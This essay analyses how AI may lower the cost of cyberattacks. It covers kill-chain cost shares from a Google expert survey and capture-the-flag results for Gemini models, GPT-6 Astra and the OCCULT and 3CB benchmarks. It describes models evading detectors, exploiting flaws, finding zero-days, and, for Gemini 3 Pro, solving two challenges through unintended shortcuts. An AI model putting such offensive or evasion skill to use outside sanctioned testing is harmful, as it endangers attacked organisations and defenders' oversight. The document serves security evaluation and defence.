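Inferring that cheaper attacks will lead to more attacks requires an assumption about how attackers behave. *Breaking the Cyber Kill Chain by Modelling Resource Costs* (2020), an earlier attempt to estimate the cost of the seven stages, cites a common version from the literature on attack modelling, in which a rational attacker doesn't launch unprofitable attacks and carries out the others in the most profitable way. Such an attacker wouldn't attempt a theft that would bring in $50,000 but cost $70,000 to carry out. If AI cut the cost by a third, to about $47,000, the theft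 would become worth doing. On this view, even a moderate saving can produce a lot of new crime if many possible attacks are only just unprofitable.

Some attackers are not near that margin. The best-studied case is Stuxnet, the worm that the United States and Israel designed to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. Slayton (2017), in *Author’s Response to Article Review 83*, estimates that it probably cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars, and that each side valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year. She argues that leaders were unlikely to focus on costs at those stakes, and a one-third discount would hardly have affected the decision. The cost-collapse argument therefore applies best to criminals and to states with small budgets. For a large intelligence agency, cheaper stages probably matter less for the money saved than for the scarce specialists they free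 for other operations.

### A basket of seven attack types

Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking attack costs over time in the way economists measure inflation. A statistical office repeatedly prices a basket of goods that households typically buy and reports how the total has changed. Here, the basket would contain typical attacks, and the prices would be the costs of their stages. Pricing the basket again for each new AI model would show whether attacks were getting cheaper, and at which stages. Each model would then receive a single "cost differential score", which may give more weight to attacks or stages that are common or critical.

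To fill the basket, they consulted experts in industry and universities, and went through public lists of major incidents, reports by security companies, and Google's own records of break-ins and AI misuse. They looked for attacks that were common, did serious harm and seemed likely to benefit from AI. These are the seven types they chose, with one of the paper's examples for each where it gives any:

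| Attack type | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Deceptive messages that get people to reveal passwords or open malicious files | Leak of the Democratic National Committee's emails, 2016 |
| Malware | Malicious software of any kind, including ransomware | WannaCry, 2017 |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming a service so that real users can't reach it | Attack on Dyn, an internet infrastructure company, 2016 |
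| Man-in-the-middle | Intercepting, and sometimes altering, traffic between two parties | Superfish adware, 2015 |
| SQL injection | Getting a website's database to run the attacker's commands | TalkTalk breach, 2015 |
| Zero-day attack | Exploiting a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about | Stuxnet, 2010 |
| Cross-site scripting | Planting code in a web page so that it runs in visitors' browsers | None |

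The third selection criterion, which favours attacks likely to benefit from AI, weakens the comparison with inflation. A statistical office chooses goods by how much people spend on them. If it favoured goods it expected to become cheaper, its index would show falling prices even when most prices were steady. Favouring attacks likely to benefit from AI is a sensible way to look for risks, but an average over those attacks would probably overstate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.

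The seven types also differ in kind, and some attacks fit more than one. SQL injection and cross-site scripting are single techniques for attacking a website. Phishing is usually the first step in a longer campaign, and malware is a tool that most campaigns use at some point. The Target breach would count as both phishing and malware. Stuxnet, listed as a zero-day attack, was also malware. The paper lists the ransomware attack on the lender LoanDepot under phishing, but the WannaCry ransomware attack under malware.

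Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ran into this problem when they based their own risk models on the seven types. They objected that the categories don't capture a full sequence of events, since phishing "is just one step of an attack". They worked with cybersecurity experts to develop scenarios that specify an attacker, a target and a route between them. In one, a capable criminal group breaks into a small company through a flaw in an internet-facing application, steals its data and encrypts the originals. It is much easier to estimate what each stage costs for an attack described in this way than for a category such as "malware".

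Some of the types don't fit the kill chain well either. An appendix to the DeepMind paper lists the main obstacles for all seven types except cross-site scripting. For denial of service, the obstacles are generating enough traffic, getting past the victim's protections, sustaining the attack and staying anonymous. None of these is clearly reconnaissance, weaponization or installation. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* came to a similar conclusion about its own use of the seven stages and suggested that denial of service, social engineering and code injection might need different sets of stages.

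### The expert survey

The list of obstacles shows where attackers struggle, but not how much each struggle costs. For that, Rodriguez and colleagues surveyed ten security experts at Google about thirteen historical attacks. The procedure had five steps:

1. Each expert received two of the thirteen attacks.
2. For every kill chain stage, the expert estimated the minimum resources that a security expert of median skill would need to carry it out without AI. The answer was a range, with a rating of the expert's confidence in it.
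3. A further round sought consensus on the estimates.
4. The researchers converted days of human work into dollars, using a salary of $500,000 a year.
5. They divided each stage's cost by the cost of the whole attack. A stage that took at least 10 per cent of the total counted as a bottleneck.

Asking for ranges has a precedent in the 2020 paper on resource costs, which DeepMind cites. In that paper's model, an analyst lists everything an attacker needs at each stage and the ways of getting it, each with a price range and a confidence between 0 and 1. Its worked example is an attack on a ship's electronic chart system. For reconnaissance, the attacker needs such a system to study, and can buy a unit for $10,000 to $30,000 or run much cheaper simulation software. A wide range can therefore reflect a choice between a cheap method and an expensive one that may be stealthier, as well as the analyst's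 uncertainty. The DeepMind survey asks for the minimum, which directs experts to the cheap end of the range.

A salary of $500,000 over 250 working days comes to $2,000 a day. A stage that takes 30 days out of 100 accounts for 30 per cent of the labour cost at any salary. The salary affects each stage's share of the total cost only when a stage also requires purchases, such as servers or a ready-made exploit. A salary of $500,000, which few criminals earn, then makes labour-intensive stages look larger compared with stages where the attacker mostly buys things.

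These are the average shares:

| Kill chain stage | Average share of the attack's cost |
|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.94% |
| Reconnaissance | 19.20% |
| Actions on objectives | 17.60% (11.00% without SolarWinds) |
| Exploitation | 9.82% |
| Delivery | 8.30% |
| Command and control | 6.40% |
| Installation | 3.20% |

These figures seem to be averages over all thirteen attacks, since they add up to roughly 100 per cent, but the paper is unclear about this. Parts of the text refer to averages over only those attacks in which the stage was a bottleneck. That can't be true of the whole table, because a stage has to reach 10 per cent to count as a bottleneck and four of the seven averages are below that. The exact total is 100.46 per cent, and rounding explains less than a tenth of the excess. The rest probably comes from a small error or from using slightly different sets of cases for different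 stages, and it is too small to affect any conclusion.

The Google experts' estimate that weaponization accounts for 36 per cent of an attack's cost is surprisingly high, because in the original kill chain it is a small, mostly automated step. They presumably included the work of writing the malware and developing the exploit, which the original definition more or less took for granted. This reading is reasonable and probably more useful for judging AI, but it makes the stage much bigger than the original one. It also makes exploitation's share of the cost look small, since triggering an exploit that already works takes little effort.

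The two cheapest stages in the survey, installation and command and control, correspond to obstacles on the paper's own list for malware: staying on the victim's machine and keeping a covert channel open. The survey and the list can both be right, because the survey averages over very different attacks and the list covers only malware. A stage can also be risky without being expensive. Setting up a covert channel may take only two days, for example, but still be when defenders notice the intruder. The paper's main text allows for this by describing a bottleneck as a stage where the attacker "faces significant hurdles" and the defender has a better chance of stopping the attack. The 10 per cent rule instead identifies bottlenecks by cost alone.

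### What a cheaper stage saves

The shares make it possible to work out how much an attacker would save if AI made particular stages cheaper. The calculation that follows is not in the DeepMind paper. Let s stand for a stage's share of the total cost and r for the fraction by which AI reduces the cost of that stage. An attack that used to cost C then costs C × (1 − total saving), where

total saving = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + s₇r₇.

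If AI halves the cost of weaponization and changes nothing else, the attacker saves 0.3594 × 0.5, or about 18 per cent of the total cost. If it instead cuts only the cost of exploitation, by 90 per cent, the attacker saves 0.0982 × 0.9, or about 8.8 per cent. The smaller cut saves about twice as much because weaponization makes up a much larger share of the total cost.

The formula also implies that progress at any one stage can reduce the total cost by no more than that stage's share. Even if weaponization were free, 64 per cent of the cost would remain, so a budget that used to pay for 100 attacks would pay for 156. That increase is serious, but to halve the total cost, AI would have to make weaponization free and also cut the cost of reconnaissance by almost three-quarters. A tenfold fall would require large reductions at nearly every stage, because weaponization, reconnaissance and actions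 on objectives together make up only 73 per cent of the cost.

When some stages become cheaper, the others make up a larger share of the total cost. If AI cut the costs of weaponization and exploitation by 90 per cent each, weaponization would make up only 6 per cent of the new total. Reconnaissance would rise to 32 per cent and actions on objectives to 30 per cent, while delivery, at 14 per cent, and command and control, at 11 per cent, would cross the threshold and become bottlenecks. The survey's figures remain useful as a baseline without AI, but they are a poor guide to where attackers are struggling at the end of 2026, after Google has seen agents write and launch exploits. Rodriguez and colleagues expected to have to revise the bottleneck analysis regularly.

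The survey gives only the shares. The reductions have to come from tests of AI models, and they should take account of what the AI costs to run, which evaluators have begun to measure. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares security agents at fixed dollar budgets, with caps as low as $2.10 in its tests of defensive work. Hughes (2026), in *Cybersecurity’s Economics Are Broken. Automation Alone Won’t Fix It*, writes that attackers can now build a working exploit in hours for roughly $2,000. He runs IBM's cybersecurity services, so he has an interest in the threat looking serious, but his figure is useful for a trial calculation. At the survey's salary, $2,000 buys one day of an expert's time. If the same exploit used to take an expert 20 working days, AI has cut its cost by 95 per cent. The saving on the whole attack would still depend on the exploit's share of the total cost.

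A stage's average share of attack costs is also a poor guide to total spending. Suppose one attack costs $100,000, with 60 per cent spent on weaponization, and another costs $10 million, with 10 per cent spent on it. The average share is 35 per cent, so halving the cost of weaponization saves the attackers an average of 17.5 per cent. But together they save only $530,000 out of $10.1 million, or about 5 per cent. The 17.5 per cent figure is better for estimating how a typical attacker's costs change, but it is badly misleading about the largest operations.

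Attackers can also reuse some of their work. Malware written for one victim often works against the next, while reconnaissance and the work inside the network have to start again. If an attacker does weaponization once and the other six stages ten times, weaponization makes up about 5 per cent of the total cost instead of 36 per cent, so making it free would save only about 5 per cent. The true share is usually somewhere in between, because defenders patch flaws and learn to recognise malware. Rodriguez and colleagues include the difficulty of repeating an attack against many targets as their fourth type of cost, but a survey that estimates the cost of one attack at a time can't measure it.

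### Weaknesses in the estimates

Ten experts were each assigned two of the thirteen attacks, for a total of twenty assignments. If every attack was assigned, at least six had only one expert before the consensus round. All ten experts also worked for Google. Its security staff are probably as well placed as anyone to make these estimates, but they see some kinds of attacker more than others, and colleagues who share training and case files can easily make the same mistakes.

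The study by Murray and colleagues gives some idea of how much a larger panel might disagree. They asked nine experts how AI would change the different parts of the risk in a single scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, varied much more than estimates of probabilities, which can't go below 0 or above 1. The number of days an attacker needs is also a quantity with no upper limit, so experts are unlikely to agree closely on it, and figures such as 35.94 per cent are too precise for this method.

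A single attack can change the averages considerably. In the SolarWinds operation, discovered in 2020, Russian state hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network management software, and thousands of organisations installed it. Leaving out SolarWinds lowers the average for actions on objectives from 17.60 to 11.00 per cent. If these are simple averages over thirteen and twelve attacks, that stage must have accounted for about 97 per cent of the cost of SolarWinds (13 × 17.60 − 12 × 11.00 = 96.8). The remaining 3 per cent seems far too little to cover everything else, including breaking into the software company and preparing the tampered update. The most likely explanation is that the hackers' long stay inside their victims' networks was very expensive, and that the kill chain counts nearly all such work as actions on objectives.

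Without SolarWinds, actions on objectives averages just above 10 per cent and exploitation just below it. The survey is too small to distinguish 11.00 from 9.82. The order of the top two stages is more certain, because weaponization is well ahead of reconnaissance with or without SolarWinds (leaving it out would raise weaponization to about 39 per cent). An evaluator could reasonably use the survey to decide that weaponization deserves more attention than installation, but it is too imprecise for choosing between exploitation and delivery.

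Estimates of the minimum resources a famous attack needed are probably too low, because experts looking back know which route worked and a minimum leaves out the routes that didn't. Slayton points out that successful intruders rarely reveal their false starts, although these are part of the effort an intrusion takes. She doubts that analysts can ever predict the minimum resources for a successful operation with useful precision, because every network, and every organisation that runs one, is complicated in its own way. Her study of Stuxnet, a single attack about which researchers had already published an unusual amount, took a great deal of work and produced estimates that she considers good only to an order of magnitude.

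The average dollar figures in the DeepMind survey add up to roughly $11 million for all thirteen attacks, or 22 years of work at the assumed salary. Slayton's estimate for Stuxnet alone is at least ten times that, though hers covers a whole state operation and the survey covers the least that a competent expert would need. The missing costs probably aren't spread over the stages in proportion to the survey's figures, so including them would change the percentages. False starts are likely to be most common in the search for flaws and in the exploration of an unfamiliar network, so the true shares of weaponization and actions on objectives may be higher than the survey's.

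### Skill as a barrier

The most serious gap between the argument and the survey concerns skill. The cost-collapse argument is partly about stages that less sophisticated attackers can't get through at all, but the survey covers what those stages cost somebody who already has the skill. Developing an exploit might take a security expert of median ability 40 days, or $80,000, while a beginner might never manage it. If AI lets the beginner do it in a week, the formula records a saving on one stage, even though an attack that was impossible for the beginner has become possible.

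*Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* treats skill separately from money. The model was originally meant to match an attack's total cost to the wealth of different kinds of attacker, but this worked poorly because the wealthiest attacker is often not the most likely one. The final version excludes any type of attacker who lacks the technical skill for any part of the attack, even if they could afford it, as well as any who lack the time, inside access or willingness to break the law. In the ship example, the main obstacle is that the chart system isn't connected to the internet, so the attacker needs someone able and willing to board the ship or bribe a crew member, which matters more than the money involved.

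Attackers can buy skill, which is a good reason to use dollar figures. The Target malware cost about $2,000, so people who could not have written it could still afford it. Where such a market exists, a price is the right way to describe the barrier that lack of skill creates. Some kinds of help are harder to buy, though. Common malware and stolen passwords are easy to find, but a beginner will have trouble finding someone competent and trustworthy to spend weeks moving quietly through a particular company's network.

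Attackers can't buy some of the knowledge they need. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Slayton writes that intelligence was the main expense of Stuxnet. The attackers had to know in detail how Iran's centrifuges worked. Engineers pass much of that knowledge to one another without writing it down or storing it on a computer, so getting it required spies on the ground. Even if a model had written the whole worm for free, the attackers would still have had to pay for this intelligence. For attacks on physical machinery, the survey's large share for weaponization may therefore exaggerate what AI can save. It may understate the savings for a criminal who has a target and a plan but can't write code, because weaponization is the only stage that criminal can't complete without help.

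## Testing models on the costly stages

Rodriguez and colleagues gave a Gemini model tasks drawn from the costly stages to see how much of each stage's cost AI could remove. That model is long out of date, but Google ran later Gemini models on the same tasks, and the company that built the tasks has since tested OpenAI's models on a similar set. Together, these tests form one of the longer records of how AI performs on particular parts of an attack.

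### Fifty unpublished challenges

Pattern Labs, a company that tests AI models for security risks and now goes by the name Irregular, developed fifty capture-the-flag challenges with DeepMind. The challenges were new and stayed unpublished, because a model may have read the solutions to public ones during training. They fall into three families:

- Vulnerability detection and exploitation: the model has to find and use a flaw in a single service, machine, protocol or application. The designers kept each challenge narrow so that the model couldn't succeed some other way, such as by stealing a password.
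- Evasion: the model has to complete a set task without setting off monitoring software.
- Network attack simulation: the model has to reach a goal in a network of connected machines, which usually takes several skills at once.

Experts sorted the challenges into four levels of difficulty. Two "strawman" challenges test only whether the model can follow simple instructions. The eight easy ones involve common flaws that a practitioner with limited experience should be able to exploit. The 28 medium ones take several steps, such as combining two flaws. The 12 hard ones can be difficult even for experienced professionals.

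The model received a goal, a description of the environment and a command line, and could issue up to 30 commands per attempt. After each command, the agent scaffold returned the output and helped the model recover from errors in using its tools. The limit is small, since a person could use 30 commands just exploring an unfamiliar network.

Rodriguez and colleagues list 32 of the challenges by kill chain stage and describe the other 18 as variants. Every stage has at least three, which supports their claim to unusually broad coverage. But the number of challenges at each stage doesn't match the stage's share of an attack's cost in the survey. Exploitation has the most challenges, eight, but accounts for about a tenth of the cost, while weaponization has four and accounts for more than a third. Some placements are also odd. Valid Accounts, ATT&CK's name for logging in with genuine credentials,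 appears under weaponization, and a technique for keeping access to a machine appears under delivery. None of the 32 involves phishing or denial of service, although both are among the study's seven attack types.

### Gemini 2.0 Flash's results

In early 2025 they tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both strawman challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the twelve hard ones. (One version of the paper gives a total of 12, with six easy and no hard challenges solved, but its own table of successes supports 11.) "Solved" means the model found the flag at least once in about 25 attempts. Overall, 16 per cent of its attempts succeeded.

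The study also gives results for four skills that it considers bottlenecks:

| Skill | Share solved | Probable count |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (staying hidden) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The study reports only the percentages. If each challenge belongs to one skill, the counts in the last column are the only whole numbers that match all four percentages and add up to 11 of 50.

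The operational security score looks less impressive given which challenges the model solved. Six of them test evasion, and all six are versions of two tasks: searching or encrypting a large file system without triggering a detector. When the testers let the model see how the detector worked, it completed the search in 50 per cent of attempts and the encryption in 44 per cent. When they hid this information, those rates fell to 5 and 10 per cent. Real intruders may know which security product a victim uses, but they rarely know exactly how it is set up.

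The difficulty levels only roughly matched the model's success rates. The challenge on the list that it solved most often, in 66 per cent of attempts, was rated medium and involved a publicly known flaw in a web server package. It succeeded less often on each of the four easy challenges it solved.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could neither carry out a whole attack nor help much with a serious one. It often made simple mistakes with commands, such as using the wrong option or inventing one. These mistakes matter more in long tasks. A model that gets 95 per cent of its commands right has a 77 per cent chance of getting through five without an error, but only a 21 per cent chance of getting through thirty. The model they tested could sometimes recover from an error, so its chance of success would have fallen less steeply. It also planned badly. It got stuck trying slight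 variations on an attack that had already failed, or fell back on generic methods, which were the main cause of its poor results in exploitation.

Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the high score in operational security partly to task length, since those challenges usually didn't need a long run of flawless commands. The ranking of skills therefore partly reflected task length. Even so, they emphasise evasion in their conclusions and call AI's ability to improve it a "substantial, yet often underestimated, threat". They had good reason to say that other evaluators had neglected evasion, but six successes on two tasks are weak evidence that AI was especially good at it.

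### From solve rates to savings

To connect test results to costs, Rodriguez and colleagues propose four measures:

1. How long a task takes with the model, compared with a person or with other tools.
2. How reliably the model succeeds.
3. How much skill the user needs, judged for example by how complicated the prompts have to be.
4. How easily the model can repeat the task against many targets.

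They would then combine the results into the model's "cost differential score". These measures are sensible, but the published experiment reports only success rates. It doesn't report how long people take on the same challenges, the cost per attempt, the skill a user needs or a cost differential score. The closest thing to a score is a heat map of six attack types against the seven stages, shaded to show where AI might reduce costs, but not by how much. The heat map includes phishing and denial of service, which none of the 32 sample challenges tests, so those rows must be based largely on judgement.

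Solve rates alone can't fill the gap. Suppose a task costs H when a person does it, an AI attempt costs a, checking the result costs v, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. An attacker who keeps trying needs 1/p attempts on average, so the fraction saved is

r = 1 − (a + v) / (p × H).

At the same solve rate, a model can save an attacker most of the cost of a task or make the task more expensive. Suppose a model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, at $5 each, on a task that would take an expert ten days, or $20,000 at the survey's salary. If failures are obvious, the attacker spends about $100 and saves 99.5 per cent. If an expert needs an hour to check each attempt, at $250, the saving falls to about 75 per cent. If each attempt still needs that check but the task would take the expert only an hour, using the model costs about twenty times as much as doing the task by hand.

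The consequences of a failed attempt also depend on where the attacker makes it. Someone developing an exploit can practise on their own copy of the software, where nineteen failures before a success may matter little. Inside a victim's network, any of those failures could set off an alarm. Counting a challenge as solved after a single success is therefore reasonable for much of weaponization but too generous for lateral movement.

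In other cases a solve rate underestimates the effort a model saves. A model that does nine-tenths of the work and then gets stuck scores zero because it never finds the flag, but it may have saved a competent attacker several days. Measuring this kind of help requires an uplift study.

Solve rates do not measure cost savings. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 30 per cent of the weaponization tasks, but there is no reason to expect it to make weaponization about 30 per cent cheaper. Treating its solve rates as savings would cut the cost of weaponization by 30 per cent, reconnaissance by 11 per cent and exploitation by 6 per cent. Its 40 per cent for operational security could be applied to installation and command and control, the two stages where the study mainly places evasion. With the survey's cost shares, the whole attack would then be about 17 per cent cheaper, but that figure is not a cost differential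 score because it assumes that solve rates equal savings.

Google's later assessments use expert judgement to estimate the missing fraction. For the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google staff reviewed more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years, each with one or two experts. They asked what every stage had cost and estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. These are the right questions, but the report doesn't publish the answers. It mentions that outside testers found the model faster than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering, but not by how much.

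### Later Gemini models on the same challenges

Google uses the challenges to judge whether a model has reached a "critical capability level", the point at which the company considers severe harm more likely unless it takes precautions. A model that crosses a lower alert threshold may reach the critical level before the next assessment. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on those models, the critical level for help with cyberattacks required "overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more", which is demanding given the survey's cost shares.

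The *Gemini 2.5* report calls the challenges the "key skills benchmark" and lists 48 of them, the original fifty without the two strawman tasks. It groups them under reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security, so exploitation no longer has its own category. Both this report and the one on Gemini 3 Pro give scores only by difficulty, which shows that the models improved but not whether they improved more at finding targets, writing malware or staying hidden.

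The improvement on the twelve hard challenges was rapid:

| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard challenges solved | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Attempts per challenge | About 25 on average | 30 to 50 in the first report, 100 in the next | 75 |
| Limit per attempt | 30 commands | 40 steps | More than 40 steps |
| Tools | Command line | Command line, Python | The same, plus web search and a reader for long files |

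Part of the rise comes from easier conditions. A model that solves a challenge in 2 per cent of attempts has a 40 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 25 attempts and a 78 per cent chance in 75. Google acknowledges that the changes in attempts, step limits and tools rule out a strict comparison, and says it would rather measure the newest model accurately than keep old conditions. But extra attempts can't explain the last increase, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had more attempts than Gemini 3 Pro and solved about half as many challenges. Two of Gemini 3 Pro's eleven successes used shortcuts that the designers hadn't intended. Google's experts counted them because the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and the model could probably have solved them properly. Without those two, Gemini 3 Pro still solved nine of the twelve challenges, which is a clear improvement.

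Google placed Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold but below the critical level, which it had by then redefined in terms of additional expected harm at a severe scale. Solving 11 out of 12 challenges would equal a 92 per cent reduction in cost, slightly more than tenfold, if solve rates translated directly into savings. Google based its assessment partly on a second set of 13 challenges from the same outside company, none of which Gemini 3 Pro completed. Each simulates a whole attack, for example reconnaissance followed by an exploit, a survey of the network and another exploit, and together they cover all seven attack types.

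A score of 0 out of 13 on whole attacks is good evidence that the model couldn't run such attacks by itself, but weaker evidence about how much it could help a person. The *Gemini 2.5* report made a similar point about Google's older challenges, saying that poor results could rule out full automation but not uplift, because the model might still speed people up at stages the challenges didn't cover. Likewise, an attacker could give Gemini 3 Pro the individual tasks, nearly all of which it could do, and handle the links between them without its help. Google's experts may have had good reasons to think this wouldn't save enough to matter, but the two scores don't show that.

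By then the hard challenges could barely measure progress, because the next model could gain only one more point. A successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, again reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. For the current generation, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance out of it. The earlier Gemini tests differed most in how they did this.

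Other developers have also had trouble with tests becoming too easy. In mid-2026, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter reported that models were outgrowing existing tests of hacking ability, and that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing frontier models.

### Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 Irregular, which had built DeepMind's challenges, published results for a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on three sets of tests. The "Atomic Challenges" are 22 narrow tasks in three families. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which the model has to plan an operation, adapt and recover from failures. FrontierCyber uses current commercial and open-source products, with no planted flaws or prepared route to the goal.

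| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 solved | 86 of 226 solved |

In DeepMind's results from early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at staying hidden and worst at exploitation. The order is reversed for GPT-6 Astra, which has a perfect score in exploitation and does worst at evasion.

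The comparison is reasonable but rough. The same company designed both sets and uses almost the same family names. But the newer set has 22 tasks instead of 50, and Irregular doesn't say how hard they are, how many attempts the models had or whether any come from the original set. The 2025 percentages are also for skills rather than families. Operational security corresponds closely to evasion, but the other skills don't match the families neatly.

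The scores also measure different things. DeepMind's 40 per cent is the share of challenges that Gemini 2.0 Flash solved at least once, whereas Irregular's 52 per cent is an average success rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average success rate across all 15 operational security challenges, counting unsolved ones as zero, was about 9 per cent. On this measure, evasion has improved a great deal since 2025, far more than comparing 40 with 52 would suggest. Exploitation has improved even more, from an average of a few per cent to 100.

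GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 atomic tasks at least once. It never failed in the other two families, so both unsolved tasks must be evasion tasks. If there are seven evasion tasks, which is a guess based on dividing 22 roughly equally among the three families, its 52 per cent score on evasion means it succeeded in about 73 per cent of its attempts at the other five. It may therefore be fairly good at avoiding most of the detectors in the set and unable to avoid one or two, but a model with an even chance of getting caught every time could also score 52 per cent.

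Exploitation is still not trivial, despite the perfect score on the atomic tasks. On FrontierCyber, where the model often has to find a new flaw in a real product, GPT-6 Astra solved 38 per cent of the challenges. It found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that let it run code on the server. It also found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had turned off the browser's sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed another flaw to get past it. The model solved none of the "Elite" challenges, and Irregular reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

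FrontierCyber also shows that it is still hard to predict which tasks will be difficult for a model. Irregular grouped the challenges by expected difficulty, but GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14 per cent of the easy ones, 15 per cent of the medium ones and 17 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, but did better on the hard ones (39 per cent) than on the medium ones (30 per cent).

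The assessment says that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on FrontierCyber were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token (the unit of text that AI companies charge for). This is closer to a cost measurement than anything in the 2025 results, but it only compares one model with another. Estimating what attackers save would also require the cost of having a person look for the same flaws.

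### Forecasting from an early profile

By September 2026, progress on narrow tasks of the kind Irregular tests had not followed the pattern that DeepMind's earlier results suggested. Those results were 40 per cent for operational security and 6 per cent for exploitation, so a security team reading them in 2025 would naturally have expected AI to give attackers better evasion first and better exploits much later.

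The reasons for Gemini 2.0 Flash's failures were a better guide to future capabilities than its scores. Mistyped commands and unimaginative planning aren't specific to any stage of an attack, and developers were already trying to fix these weaknesses for ordinary programming work. Fixing them was bound to help most with the tasks that had been failing because of them, so a low score in exploitation could rise quickly. The same score would have been more reassuring if the model had failed because it lacked something that general progress was unlikely to provide, such as access to a victim's private documents.

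Evasion may be improving more slowly because it provides less feedback. An exploit usually works or fails visibly, so a model can correct it and try again. If a detector shows no alert, the attacker doesn't know whether it detected anything, and by the time someone responds, it may be too late to change the method. The sharp drop in Gemini 2.0 Flash's results when testers hid the detector's workings fits this explanation, but the evidence is far from conclusive. GPT-6 Astra was barely better at evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a few very difficult tasks could also explain that result.

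Defenders relying on a 2025 profile of models' capabilities would now underrate AI-written exploits. The current profile suggests that monitoring for intruders is still worthwhile. But models could improve at evasion as quickly as they did at exploitation, so defenders should check new evasion results before relying on monitoring for long.

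## Test sets built on ATT&CK tactics and techniques

DeepMind decided what to test by asking which stages take attackers the most resources. Other evaluators start from the ATT&CK matrix. They pick a technique, write a question or practical task that calls for it, and record the result under the technique's ID. Defenders can then look up the ID to find out how to detect or prevent what the model did. Designers can also use the matrix to see what they have left out. But they are tempted to advertise how much of the matrix a test covers, which is less meaningful than it seems.

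### OCCULT, MITRE's own framework

MITRE began work on OCCULT, a framework of this kind, in spring 2024. In *What Lies Beneath the Surface*, the slides for a conference talk, Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne (2024) complained that existing tests had no graduated approach and that defenders could barely understand the results. They proposed defining each test case by the offensive capability it examines, how an attacker would use the model, and how much reasoning it demands. GBHackers, a security news site, lists three uses: answering a person's questions, working alongside other tools, and acting autonomously. Naming the use is an improvement because a model described as "good at lateral movement" might only give good advice, or it might break into the next machine itself.

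The first of OCCULT's tests is multiple choice. An expert in simulated attacks writes a scenario with questions about it, and software varies the details so that a model can't just recall the answers. One scenario, about taking over a Windows network, covers all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time and 46 techniques. In 2024 the tested models averaged 70 per cent. They did well on questions about Scheduled Task/Job and badly on those about Brute Force, the well-known technique of guessing passwords.

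However, results for single techniques are based on very few questions. Cybersecurity News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* lists 30 questions and 44 techniques for the scenario, so some questions must count towards several techniques, and one wrong answer can make a model look weak at all of them. Guessing also raises the scores. If each question had four options, a model that knew 60 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 70 per cent on average.

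The test soon became too easy. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was the first to answer more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. According to GBHackers, it scored 91.8 per cent on a set of 183 questions. Cybersecurity News reports that DeepSeek-R1 got a perfect score on the 30-question scenario, while Mixtral 8x22B, an older open model, scored 60 per cent.

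Another test compares models with BloodHound, an open-source program that maps routes to valuable accounts in a Windows network. The model receives a plain-English version of each of 12 standard BloodHound queries, along with data about an invented network, and has to find the same users, groups and machines. The testers treat BloodHound's answers as correct, so a model cannot score higher than a tool attackers already have. A high score would still show that the model can read a large amount of network data (about 32,000 tokens per query) accurately.

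OCCULT's most practical test uses CyberLayer, a simulated network in which a model can choose from more than 60 actions based on real tools. In one scenario, the model must move from one specified machine to another without guidance. Each model gets 15 runs, and fewer actions mean a better score. This measure is sensible because every extra action may leave a trace for defenders to find. Kouremetis and colleagues reported marked improvements in the newer Llama and Mixtral models on CyberLayer.

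Marissa Dotter, one of OCCULT's designers, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025) that CyberLayer is meant to be "indistinguishable from a real terminal". Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues object in their review of such benchmarks, *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* (2025), that CyberLayer leaves out the low-level workings of the operating system and restricts the model to predefined actions. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the output may look entirely real even if an action that nobody programmed has no effect. CyberLayer can therefore test whether a model chooses well among known actions, but not whether it would invent a new one.

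### 3CB and its fifteen challenges

Anurin, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, tried to test each tactic in practice. They wrote 15 new capture-the-flag challenges, each based on a particular technique, and kept the four hardest private. For Lateral Movement, the model has to take over somebody else's open connection to another machine. For Impact, it has to deface a website.

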